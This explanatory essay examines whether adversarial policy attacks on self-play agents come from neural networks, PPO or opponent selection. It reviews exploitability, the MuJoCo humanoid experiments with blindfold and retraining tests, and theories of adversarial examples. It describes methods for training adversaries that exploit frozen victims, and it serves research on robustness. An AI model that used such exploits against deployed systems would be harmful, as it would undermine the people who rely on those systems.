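# Are Adversarial Policy Attacks Caused by Neural Networks or by the PPO Training Algorithm?

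## What the question asks

In machine learning, an adversarial policy is a way of playing that beats a particular trained opponent by triggering its mistakes. It may play badly against anyone else. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known early cases, in which simulated humanoid robots lost to opponents that mostly lay or knelt on the ground. The losing robots were all controlled by neural networks, and all had learned by self-play (practice against versions of themselves or of a training partner) using the same algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The result therefore left the cause open. Neural networks might be fragile in any competitive game, or PPO might produce fragile players where another algorithm would not. Telling these explanations apart requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

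### Learning against an opponent that never changes

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a board position or the angles of its joints, takes an action, and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the policy collects more reward over time.

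With two agents, each player's result also depends on what the other does. The robot games were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Gleave and colleagues kept to such games because in a partly cooperative activity like driving, even the best possible policy may be open to exploitation. (A car that always brakes for pedestrians will lose time to anyone who likes stepping into the road.)

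The attacker takes a trained agent, the victim, holds its weights fixed, and trains a second agent, the adversary, to make the victim fail. Learning in a two-player game is normally difficult because the opponent may be learning too, so a move that worked earlier can stop working. Here the victim always reacts by the same rule, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment.

Write sₜ for the state of the game at step t, aₜ for the adversary's action and bₜ for the victim's. The victim's fixed policy supplies bₜ, and the rules of the game then turn sₜ, aₜ and bₜ into the next state, sₜ₊₁. Fold those two steps into one and what remains is an ordinary one-player problem, which the field calls a Markov decision process. The attacker looks for the policy π that maximises

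E [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], where π supplies each aₜ.

R is the adversary's reward, E is the average over many games, and γ is a discount slightly below one (0.99 in the robot experiments) that makes later rewards count a little less. The victim's policy enters the formula only through its effect on the next state and the reward. In the robot games, the adversary got a positive reward at the end for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie. The objective therefore rewards any behaviour that wins against this one victim, whether or not it is good play in general.

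The attacker does not need to see the victim's weights. In the setup used by Gleave and colleagues, the attacker can play against the victim without limit but cannot look inside it, so it has to learn by trial and error even when the rules of the game are public.

A frozen victim is mostly realistic. Developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which attacks teams of agents, adds that a manufacturer may leave months or years between updates, and that one successful adversary then threatens every customer with the same model. The test is still harsh. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Gleave expressed some sympathy for the victims, saying that a chess player who forgot each game and had to keep facing the same opponent would probably also make some terrible blunder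 reliably.

### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, the exact solution to the attacker's problem is called a best response, the policy that does best against one fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average result is the same in every equilibrium, and this result is called the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond that value.

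Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of the time and loses 20%, for an average gain of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 points a game. Always playing rock would earn 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. No mixture of the three can do better than the best of them, so always playing paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.3. Exploitability would be 1 for a player who always chose rock, and 0 for one who chose each move a third of the time, because that player would break even on average against any opponent.

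Always playing paper is a simple example of an adversarial policy. It wins 0.3 points per game on average against this victim, but it would lose every game to an opponent who always played scissors. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a non-transitive game, one in which A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. The example involves no neural network and no PPO, and the victim could be a person choosing moves according to three fixed percentages.

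When the two seats in a game differ, as in poker, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, average the return of a worst-case opponent who plays half of the games in each seat. Finding that opponent is harder, because an exact best response requires searching the whole game, which is infeasible for Go or full-scale poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore trained a best response using reinforcement learning and search. They tested it in Leduc poker, which is small enough to compute the exact answer. Against a player who acted at random, their neural-network version won a total of 4.07 points over both seats, compared with 4.74 for a perfect best response.

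A learned adversary gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim is. If it beats the victim by more than the value of the game, the victim was not playing an equilibrium policy. If it fails, the victim may be sound, or the adversary's training may have missed a weakness.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also considering how much training the exploit takes. The robot results were surprising because the victims looked like the strong chess player. So did the Go program KataGo, which lost over 97% of games to adversaries that amateurs easily defeat, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

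### Changing the input and changing the game

An older line of research attacks the agent's input directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) took agents trained on Atari games and made small changes to the screen image before the policy received it. In one case, the policy missed the ball in Pong even though the change was too small to survive conversion to an ordinary 8-bit image. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen to make a model err, and an observation attack is one that alters the victim's input in this way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalizes this as a setting in which the agent acts on a false state, while the environment's next state depends on the true one.

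An adversary in a shared game has no such access. It can change only the state of the game, which the victim still observes accurately.

The two attacks look similar when described formally. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that, for a fixed policy, the strongest observation attack is also the solution of a one-player problem. *CIVA* (2026) describes a learned attack of this sort, in which the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's and the attacker can change each input value by at most a small amount ε. The terminology is also ambiguous. A survey, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), uses "adversarial policy" for any trained attacker, including one that only edits inputs, whereas Gleave and colleagues use it for an opponent acting in the same environment as the victim.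 A claim that "adversarial policies" work against some algorithm could therefore refer to either attack.

The difference matters because each weakness can exist without the other. An Atari agent playing alone has no opponent to exploit it, but altered pixels can still ruin its score. The rock-heavy player has no input to alter, since it observes nothing before choosing a move, but it still loses 0.3 points a game.

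Most cases lie somewhere in between. The humanoid adversaries won largely through what their victims saw, so evidence from observation attacks is relevant to them. But the two kinds of attacker can produce different inputs. In the robot games, as Gleave explained to Filan, the simulator does not let limbs pass through each other, joints bend only so far, and a goalkeeper who leaves the goal area loses. An attacker who edits inputs can ignore these constraints, but must keep each change within the limit ε. An adversarial policy has no such limit. Over the course of a game, it can steer play into situations far from anything in the victim's training, even though the victim observes them accurately. A network could therefore pass every test with small input changes and still fail in those situations, or fail the tests and never meet an opponent able to produce the inputs that caused the failure.

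### The choice that "network or PPO" leaves out

Anyone who trains a game-playing agent has to choose at least an architecture, an update rule and a way to select the opponents it plays during training. The architecture is the form of the network, such as a multilayer perceptron (plain stacked layers), a convolutional network (common for images) or a transformer. The update rule turns collected experience into new weights. PPO is an update rule that limits how far each step can move the policy. DQN (Deep Q-Network) is another, which learns to estimate the value of each action and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Self-play, such as training against the latest copy of the agent, is a way to select opponents. A developer can replace that copy with a large and varied pool of opponents without changing the network or PPO.

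The choice between the network and PPO therefore omits the possible cause that Gleave has emphasised. Gleave told Filan that much of the problem is not specific to deep networks, but arises when any powerful function approximator (a model flexible enough to fit almost any pattern) trains by self-play without adequate coverage of the situations it could meet.

Researchers can vary these choices separately, at least roughly. Huang and colleagues used one architecture for three update rules. Rudolph and colleagues used the same network, with three layers of 512 units, for seven algorithms, though some of the seven also change whom the learner plays. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) separated update rule from opponent selection more cleanly in *BluffJAX*, a collection of card and bluffing games. They trained agents for two small poker games with PPO and with PQN, a relative of DQN. In plain self-play,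 exploitability tended to oscillate under both. They then used each algorithm inside neural fictitious self-play, in which the learner trains towards a best response while a second network imitates its average past behaviour. Both ended up less exploitable, so the training scheme mattered under either update rule in that experiment. This result may not generalise. In five larger games and over 7,000 training runs, Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO in self-play matched or beat the original version of neural fictitious self-play.

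The three choices also interact. As Huang and colleagues note, a reinforcement learner gathers its own training data, so the update rule affects which situations it encounters. The update rule can also limit what the agent is able to do, so replacing PPO can make a player easier to exploit. A standard DQN policy, for example, always takes the action with the highest estimated value. In single-round rock-paper-scissors, it therefore plays the same move every time and loses one point a game to a best response, regardless of its network or training opponents.

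The question's wording can also mislead because PPO may have trained the victim, the adversary or both. Only its use on the victim bears on whether PPO causes the weakness. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries with PPO. *GARIP* (2026) tests agents from several self-play methods by freezing each one and training a new PPO opponent against it, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does much the same to players of the fighting game Street Fighter. PPO's success in these tests shows that it is good at finding weaknesses. Other algorithms can find them too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used DQN to attack Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The attackers won about 1.0 units a round against an early version of Solly and about 0.25 against later versions.

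### How much "fundamental" claims

Someone who blames the network may say that the weakness is fundamental, and the word can carry claims of very different strength.

The strongest version of the claim is that no learner of any kind could avoid the weakness. If that means no policy without the weakness exists, it is false for finite two-player zero-sum games, because Nash's theorem guarantees a policy that no opponent can beat on average by more than the value of the game. (The theorem does not strictly cover robots with continuously variable joint forces.) But perhaps no learner with a realistic amount of experience can find such a policy, or get close to it, in a game as large as Go.

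A weaker claim is that no neural network can avoid the weakness, though some other kind of learner might. This claim too must be restricted to large games, since a network can easily output the optimal strategy for rock-paper-scissors, which is to play each move with probability one third. With that restriction it is a serious hypothesis, and a single network that withstood determined attack in a large game would refute it. Comparing architectures tests only part of the hypothesis, because if a convolutional network and a transformer both fail, the fault may lie in neural networks generally or in the training they shared.

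The most modest claim is that standard training usually produces exploitable networks, and that developers can remove the weakness by using more computing power or giving up some ordinary playing strength. Gleave's remarks to Filan come close to this claim. Gleave did not expect any training procedure to eliminate the problem fully without a lot of compute. But "standard training" includes an update rule and a way of choosing opponents, so a person could accept this version of "fundamental" and still blame PPO or self-play.

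## The robot experiments that raised the question

The robots that lost to opponents lying on the ground came from OpenAI. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained them to show that simple contests can produce complicated skills, and released the finished policies publicly. Gleave and colleagues attacked those policies instead of training their own victims. Gleave told Filan that this seemed fairer, because nobody could blame the result on the attackers' training mistakes. It also meant keeping every choice Bansal and colleagues had made, and the dispute about causes is about those choices.

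### The games and the victims

The games run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and each has two robots. The humanoid has 17 motorised joints. The "ant" has four legs and 8 motorised joints. A robot observes the state of its own body, the contact forces on it, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues used four games:

- **You Shall Not Pass.** A humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The runner is the victim.
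- **Kick and Defend.** This is a penalty shootout between humanoids, with the kicker as the victim. The goalie wins if the ball does not go in.
- **Sumo Humans.** Two humanoids share a round arena, and a wrestler wins by still standing after the other has fallen.
- **Sumo Ants.** The contest is the same, with ant bodies.

Gleave and colleagues changed one sumo rule. If a wrestler fell over before its opponent touched it, they counted a loss, whereas Bansal and colleagues had counted a draw. This change helps an adversary that wins without contact. But the victims had good reason to stay on their feet under the old rule too, because both wrestlers lost 1,000 points in a draw, as many as for a defeat.

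Bansal and colleagues state that they used PPO with a clipping parameter of 0.2, which removes any further gain from making an action over 20% more or less likely than it was when the robot collected the experience. They used no entropy bonus, an optional extra reward for keeping actions varied. Each victim trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. For roughly the first 10–15% of a typical run, the robots also earned points for basics such as standing and moving forward. After that, only the result of the game counted.

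The networks were small. The policy in You Shall Not Pass was a multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 128 units. The other three games used an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries information from one timestep to the next, also with 128 units. Bansal and colleagues chose the LSTM for those games because perceptrons had done badly in early trials. Gleave and colleagues later extracted layers of only 64 units from some of the released networks, so those may have been even smaller.

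Each robot trained against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. Bansal and colleagues had first tried using only the newest version, but one robot would get ahead early and the other never recovered. They also compared several rules for choosing opponents in humanoid sumo. Agents trained only against the newest opponent won 25% of their games against agents trained under the other rules, while agents trained against opponents drawn from the more recent half of the training history won 63%.

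Even so, Bansal, Mordatch and colleagues found that the robots overfitted to their opponents when training went on for very long. A policy became good against the type of opponent it knew but did not generalise to others, such as opponents trained from a different random seed. Their OpenAI post on the project, *competitive self play*, describes policies "precisely tailored to counter specific opponents" that failed against new ones. This was a mild form of the problem, seen two years before anyone attacked the victims. To reduce the overfitting, they trained several policies in parallel and let them all play each other. In a test with three policies, this clearly helped the humanoid wrestlers and made little difference to the ants. The released victims may not have benefited, since Gleave and colleagues describe them as having trained in pairs.

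The reward scheme used in training, which is separate from both the networks and PPO, may also matter. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker that stopped the runner 1,000 points if it was still standing when the game ended and nothing if it had fallen. A successful goalie got 500 extra points for having touched the ball and another 500 for being upright. They found that these bonuses made the goalie's defending look more realistic. The rewards probably also meant that the runners and kickers seldom faced a capable opponent that lay down. The adversaries earned the full reward for any win, whether or not they were standing.

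### What the adversaries won

Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as many as its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, stresses that the method was ordinary, since the same algorithm had trained the victims' normal opponents.

The adversaries started from random weights and received no early rewards for standing or moving. Gleave had expected this to fail because a beginner rarely beats a skilled victim and so has almost nothing to learn from. He credited a co-author, Michael Dennis, with persisting. Starting from a normal opponent, which already won many of its games, brought no further improvement. Gleave took this to mean that self-play had reached only a local equilibrium.

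Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per victim, kept the best, and played 1,000 games for each pairing. For comparison, they included an opponent that moved at random and one that exerted no force.

| Game | Victims | Adversary's win rate | Win rate of random and motionless opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 perceptron | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 3 LSTMs | 93% (median victim) | as high as 30–50% |
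| Sumo Humans | 3 LSTMs | 88%, 62% and 45% | under 1% |
| Sumo Ants | 4 LSTMs | at most 12% | under 1% |

You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest result. The normal blocker won 47% of games against the runner, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. Each pairing played 1,000 games, so chance can't explain the 39-point difference.

The margin was smaller in Kick and Defend. According to Gleave and colleagues' presentation slides, a normal goalie already won 80% of games against the median kicker, and the adversary won 93%. The adversary again never stood up, and it did not try to block the ball.

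In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The other two lost 62% and 45% of games, but normal opponents did better than the adversary against both. (Elsewhere in the paper, each of these three figures differs by one percentage point.) It is still surprising that kneeling won even 45% of matches, but these two victims were not uniquely vulnerable to an adversary.

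In both games where the adversary clearly outdid normal opponents, it played the defender, who wins whenever the other robot fails at a difficult task. An adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalie, then get up and score. Gleave told Filan that early attempts had worked somewhat better with the goalie as the adversary, and that the team had not gone back to adversarial kickers after improving its method. He suspected that they exist but are harder to find.

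An independent reproduction, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, attacked the same released victims with a newer implementation of PPO. Its adversaries won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass and 81% in Kick and Defend. Results again varied a lot between victims in Sumo Humans, and the attack failed against every ant. So the exploits do not depend on one team's code. But because the victims were the same, the reproduction doesn't show whether robots trained another way would share the weakness.

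### Ruling out simpler explanations

The random and motionless opponents tested whether the victims fail against any opponent that behaves oddly. In three of the four games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time. A runner, for example, can get past a limp or randomly twitching body, so the adversary must have found something more specific than unfamiliar behavior. The comparison is less informative in Kick and Defend, where an opponent that does nothing sometimes wins because the kicker misses.

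However, the runner may have met helpless opponents in training, which would make its success against them weaker evidence that it copes with unfamiliar opponents. The victims had trained against older versions of their partners, and the oldest of these may have been little better than random. Bansal and colleagues note that a humanoid with a random policy cannot stand and loses within a few steps.

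Another possibility is that the adversary was getting in the victim's way. To check, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the victims without changing their weights, by replacing the opponent's position in their observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. In You Shall Not Pass, the blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time. The blindfold raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%.

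The blindfold test is the most informative one in the paper. It shows that the adversary did not win by physically blocking the runner. It also shows that the runner's network already had the skill needed to win, because the same weights, driving the same body, got the runner past the same adversary almost every time once the information about the adversary's limbs was removed. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, since it can ignore whatever is useless, but this runner did far worse. The test does not show why the runner responded so badly to what it observed. The network might be inherently oversensitive to such inputs, or its training might never have included them.

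The blindfold also revealed a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats the normal runner, the blindfolded runner beats the adversary, and the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner. Gleave and colleagues found this surprising because the human versions of these sports mostly lack such cycles. A professional footballer, for example, reliably beats an amateur. They advised caution about self-play, which relies on the assumption that beating the current opponent means getting better in general.

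The original paper reports the same trend in the other games, but the evidence there is less certain. In a reproduction, *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the blindfold worked just as well in You Shall Not Pass, where the runner won over 99% of games against the adversary, but it generally made victims worse in the other games. The reproduction kept the blindfolded values fixed, and it attributes the original result to updating them as the victim moved. Some of these values give positions relative to the victim, so keeping them fixed while the victim moves describes an opponent that moves along with it.

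Poor balance may not explain why the humanoids fell so often, because they were fairly stable, at least when pushed. Bansal and colleagues had put a sumo-trained humanoid in a simulated wind, with zeros in place of the opponent's position. At the weakest force they report, it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for a humanoid trained only to walk. It also stayed up longer at every stronger force, though by a shrinking margin.

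### Ants, humanoids and the number of dimensions

Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. An opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the humanoid's observation and 15 in the ant's. In Sumo, which exists with both bodies, the best adversary won 88% of games against a humanoid victim but only 12% against an ant. This fits the hypothesis and agrees with earlier findings that image classifiers with higher-dimensional inputs are more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

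The ant and humanoid bodies differ in much more than the number of dimensions. An ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and Gleave told Filan that it stays up even if it exerts a roughly constant force at its joints, so a confused ant may remain standing. A humanoid has to balance constantly. Filan suggested having an ant attack a humanoid, which would separate the victim's stability from the number of dimensions the attacker controls. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI had not released any policies trained for that match.

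There are at least two further differences. Gleave and colleagues tuned the attack's settings on Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans, not on the ants. Also, a more varied pool of opponents did not help the ants, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because ants behave much the same from one training run to the next. If ants have fewer distinct ways to fight, ordinary self-play might cover most of them, and that coverage would explain the ants' resistance.

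The low win rate may also understate what an adversary can do to an ant, since an ant that can't beat its opponent has a weakness too, though a less dramatic one than falling over. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) describes a later attack on the same four games that won more often than earlier attacks in Kick and Defend and Sumo Humans. In Sumo Ants, it had the highest combined rate of wins and draws but won less often than the baseline adversary, because it had in effect learned to play for draws.

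The comparison is suggestive at most, because it covers only two bodies and they differ in so many ways. It does show that PPO and self-play together do not always produce a victim that collapses, since Bansal and colleagues trained the ants with the same algorithm, the same sort of opponents and the same kind of network as the humanoid wrestlers.

### Inside the victim's network

The last diagnostic uses activations, the numbers a network's units produce on the way from observation to action. Gleave and colleagues recorded them over 20,000 timesteps of play against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model, a mixture of 20 bell-shaped distributions, to the activations from games against one normal opponent. The model estimates how likely a new set of activations would be in a normal game.

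Activations were least likely in games against the adversary and slightly more likely in games against the random opponent. With other normal opponents, they were generally nearly as likely as in fresh games against the original one, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as with the random opponent. Gleave told Filan that the released wrestlers also had quite different win rates against each other, so they had probably learned distinct styles.

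The adversary does push the network into unusual internal states, but these states are evidently not enough to make a victim lose. The random opponent produced them too, and runners and wrestlers beat it almost every time. The analysis also doesn't distinguish a cause from a symptom, since a runner that is already falling will have unusual activations whatever made it fall. Gleave's best guess was that the victims had learned to rely on features of an opponent's posture that predict its next move in normal play, and that the adversary pushes these features to extremes. None of the experiments tested that guess.

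### Retraining the victim against its adversary

If the runner lost because it had never met such an opponent, practicing against one should help. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for another 20 million timesteps, with half of its games against the adversary and half against a normal opponent. According to their slides, the adversary's win rate against the runner fell from 86% to 11%. Gleave reports that the retrained runner did only slightly worse against normal opponents.

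The retrained runner kept the same architecture, and changing its training opponents was enough to remove the weakness the adversary had exploited. So a small perceptron can represent a policy that beats this adversary most of the time and still plays well against normal blockers.

The attackers then repeated the attack on the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won 88% of games by tripping the runner instead of flailing on the ground. Gleave took this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, because the new adversary had to make contact. Gleave may be right about the kind of attack required, but the runner was no safer than before as measured by win rate.

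The new adversary also won 76% of games against the original runner, which it had never trained against. The second weakness was therefore mostly there from the start, and retraining had not removed it. One round of retraining on one runner is not enough to tell whether more rounds would eventually stop the attacks, or how many it would take. Later researchers have tried longer programmes of retraining.

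### What all eleven victims had in common

Gleave and colleagues attacked eleven victims. Each had a small network and was trained with PPO through self-play against older versions of a partner. Because these three factors never varied, the experiments cannot show how much each contributed to the victims' vulnerability. The victims also shared a simulator, a research team, and early rewards for standing and moving.

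The architecture varied a little, with a perceptron for the runner and LSTMs for the other victims. The attack worked on both, so a memory of recent timesteps is not a sufficient defence. But the perceptron was used in only one game and the LSTMs only in the others, so we can't tell whether either is more fragile. The evidence is also thinner than the number of victims suggests, because the 86% win rate, the blindfolded runner's 99% and the published retraining figures all come from a single trained runner.

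In their slides, Gleave and colleagues list three limitations: they had tested only one suite of environments, they had tested only victims trained by self-play, and the adversary's actions had a relatively simple effect on what the victim observed, since moving a limb directly changes the numbers that describe it. The list includes self-play but not PPO or network size. In the interview with Filan, Gleave added that the robots were decent kickers but that the team had not attacked any truly state-of-the-art system. Gleave expected that a stronger policy consisting of a network alone would still be vulnerable, but that one which also searched several moves ahead, as the Go program AlphaGo does, would be much harder to fool.

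## The case that neural networks are vulnerable by nature

Much research supports Gleave's expectation, most of it on image classifiers. A classifier learns from labelled pictures, without PPO or self-play. Yet an attacker allowed to change every pixel slightly can make an ordinary classifier mislabel most pictures. The robots might also have failed if they had been trained without PPO or self-play.

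Researchers have offered several explanations for why neural networks are vulnerable, and more than one may be right. Most experiments use three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes, each stored as 3,072 numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

### Small changes that add up

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. Adding ηᵢ to input i changes the sum by wᵢηᵢ. This is largest when the attacker moves the input up by ε if its weight is positive and down by ε if it is negative, for a gain of ε|wᵢ|. Over all d inputs, the greatest possible shift is therefore

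ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = ε × m × d,

where m is the average absolute weight. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, a unit with 1,000 inputs shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1.0. A unit with 24 inputs, the number of joint positions through which a humanoid robot appears to its opponent, shifts by only 0.024. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With 1,000 equal weights they typically add up to about 0.03, which is why a classifier can cope with noise and still fail under attack.

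The comparison between 1,000 and 24 inputs assumes that the average weight stays the same. But engineers usually give a unit smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The shift then grows only with the square root of d, so the 24-input unit would reach about 0.15 instead of 0.024, and more inputs would still help the attacker, but much less.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual components of deep networks are close to linear because designers choose components that are easy to train. They tested this with a one-step attack that works out whether raising each pixel would increase or reduce the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On MNIST, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, a network of piecewise-linear units mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence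 of 97.6%. A classifier with no hidden layers mislabelled 99.9%, so a model can be vulnerable without being deep. Averaging the predictions of twelve networks gave little protection.

A radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored point, behaved differently. It still got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, so a user could have spotted most of them by their low confidence. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not get deeper versions to fit the training data well.

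Many networks divide the space of inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, a picture and its altered version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the output's slope changes more often along the direction of attack than along a random one. This rules out the literal version of the explanation, but the adding-up argument only requires the output to climb overall, which it can do even if its slope changes many times.

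Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent practically any function, including one that resists small changes, but that ordinary training does not reward this resistance. When they trained a larger network on both normal and altered digits (adversarial training), its error under the one-step attack was 17.9%. The weakness therefore depends partly on what the training rewards.

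### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

Another argument doesn't depend on any details of the network. It uses a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a globe with a radius of 1, the band within 0.1 of the plane of the equator covers 10% of the surface. On the corresponding sphere in 24 dimensions, the band covers a little over a third of the surface, and in 3,072 dimensions it covers more than 99.9999%. These proportions are the same whichever way the equator is drawn. If a classifier gives one label to half of such a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point in the other half is a short step from the boundary.

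Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem with three main assumptions:

- The examples of a class lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. Their density is nowhere more than V times what it would be if they were spread evenly over the whole sphere.
- The classifier labels every point on the sphere, and gives this class's label to at most half of it.
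- The attacker can move an example in any direction along the surface, up to a distance ε.

Pick a random example of the class. With probability at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2),

either the classifier already gets it wrong or the attacker can change its label. The proof relies on an isoperimetric inequality. Of all regions that cover at least half the sphere, a half-sphere grows least when its border moves outward by ε, and in high dimensions even a half-sphere soon swallows nearly everything.

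Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that if a classifier gets a fixed small share of a sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of dimensions d grows. The table applies this result and the related theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to 24 dimensions and to the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. The figures for Shafahi and colleagues' theorem use V = 2, which describes two classes, each spread evenly over half the sphere.

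| | 24 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that must be wrong or open to attack at ε = 0.1 | no guarantee (the formula gives a negative number) | all but about 3 in 10 million |
| Distance at which the theorem covers 99% of examples | 0.65 (an angle of 37°) | 0.056 (3.2°) |
| Approximate average distance to the nearest error, if 1% of the sphere is wrong | 0.47 | 0.042 |

Gilmer and colleagues also trained networks to tell apart two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. One network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that moved points along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. In trials with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors, although some may have existed. For three architectures,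 one with 29 million weights, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate.

If geometry causes the weakness, it is hard to attribute it to neural networks in particular. The theorems apply to any classifier, including a decision tree or a person, so they would support the broader claim that no learner can escape the weakness. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) is more specific to neural networks. It applies the same kind of geometry to convolutional networks with random weights. No training algorithm has shaped those weights, so training cannot be the cause of these networks' adversarial examples.

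The main objection is that real pictures are not spread out like points on a sphere. In the theorem, a class that evenly fills a fraction f of the sphere has V = 1/f. At 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the guarantee disappears once V exceeds about 7 million, and photographs of cats surely take up far less than a seven-millionth of all possible pixel arrangements. Shafahi and colleagues accept the point and conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They imagine enlarging MNIST digits by turning each pixel into a 2 × 2 block. This quadruples the number of dimensions, but the change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in step with the size of the picture, so the extra dimensions don't make the digits easier to fool. CIFAR-10 pictures have about as many dimensions as the enlarged digits, but classifiers for them are far easier to fool.

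Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST itself. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of digits and lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real convolutional network got 0.7% wrong, but its errors lay an average distance of only 1.3 away. Geometry alone allows errors about five times as far away, so something in the network or its training must account for the rest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, also concludes that the geometric argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

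Another experiment with the two spheres points to training, rather than architecture, as the source of the errors. Gilmer and colleagues built a simple network that could represent a perfect boundary between the spheres. It learned one when given unlimited data, but with a million examples it got 325 of its 500 coefficients wrong. They then started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. Its average score improved, but within 1,000 steps training had moved it far enough from the perfect solution that the attack could find errors.

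### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to the data. It defines a feature as any number computed from a picture, such as a score for how furry it looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the most damaging small change allowed to the picture. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network can learn to recognize cats by a faint texture as readily as by their ears.

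Their best-known experiment tested whether such faint patterns carry information. They picked a target class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, altered the picture slightly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A person would still see a dog in a picture now labelled "cat". They then trained new networks only on these altered pictures and tested them on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

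If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new networks should have learned nothing useful. When Ilyas and colleagues chose targets at random, the networks got 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, the target depended on the original class, so that every picture of a dog, for example, might be given the target "cat". What a person could see in the pictures then consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the harsher version, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

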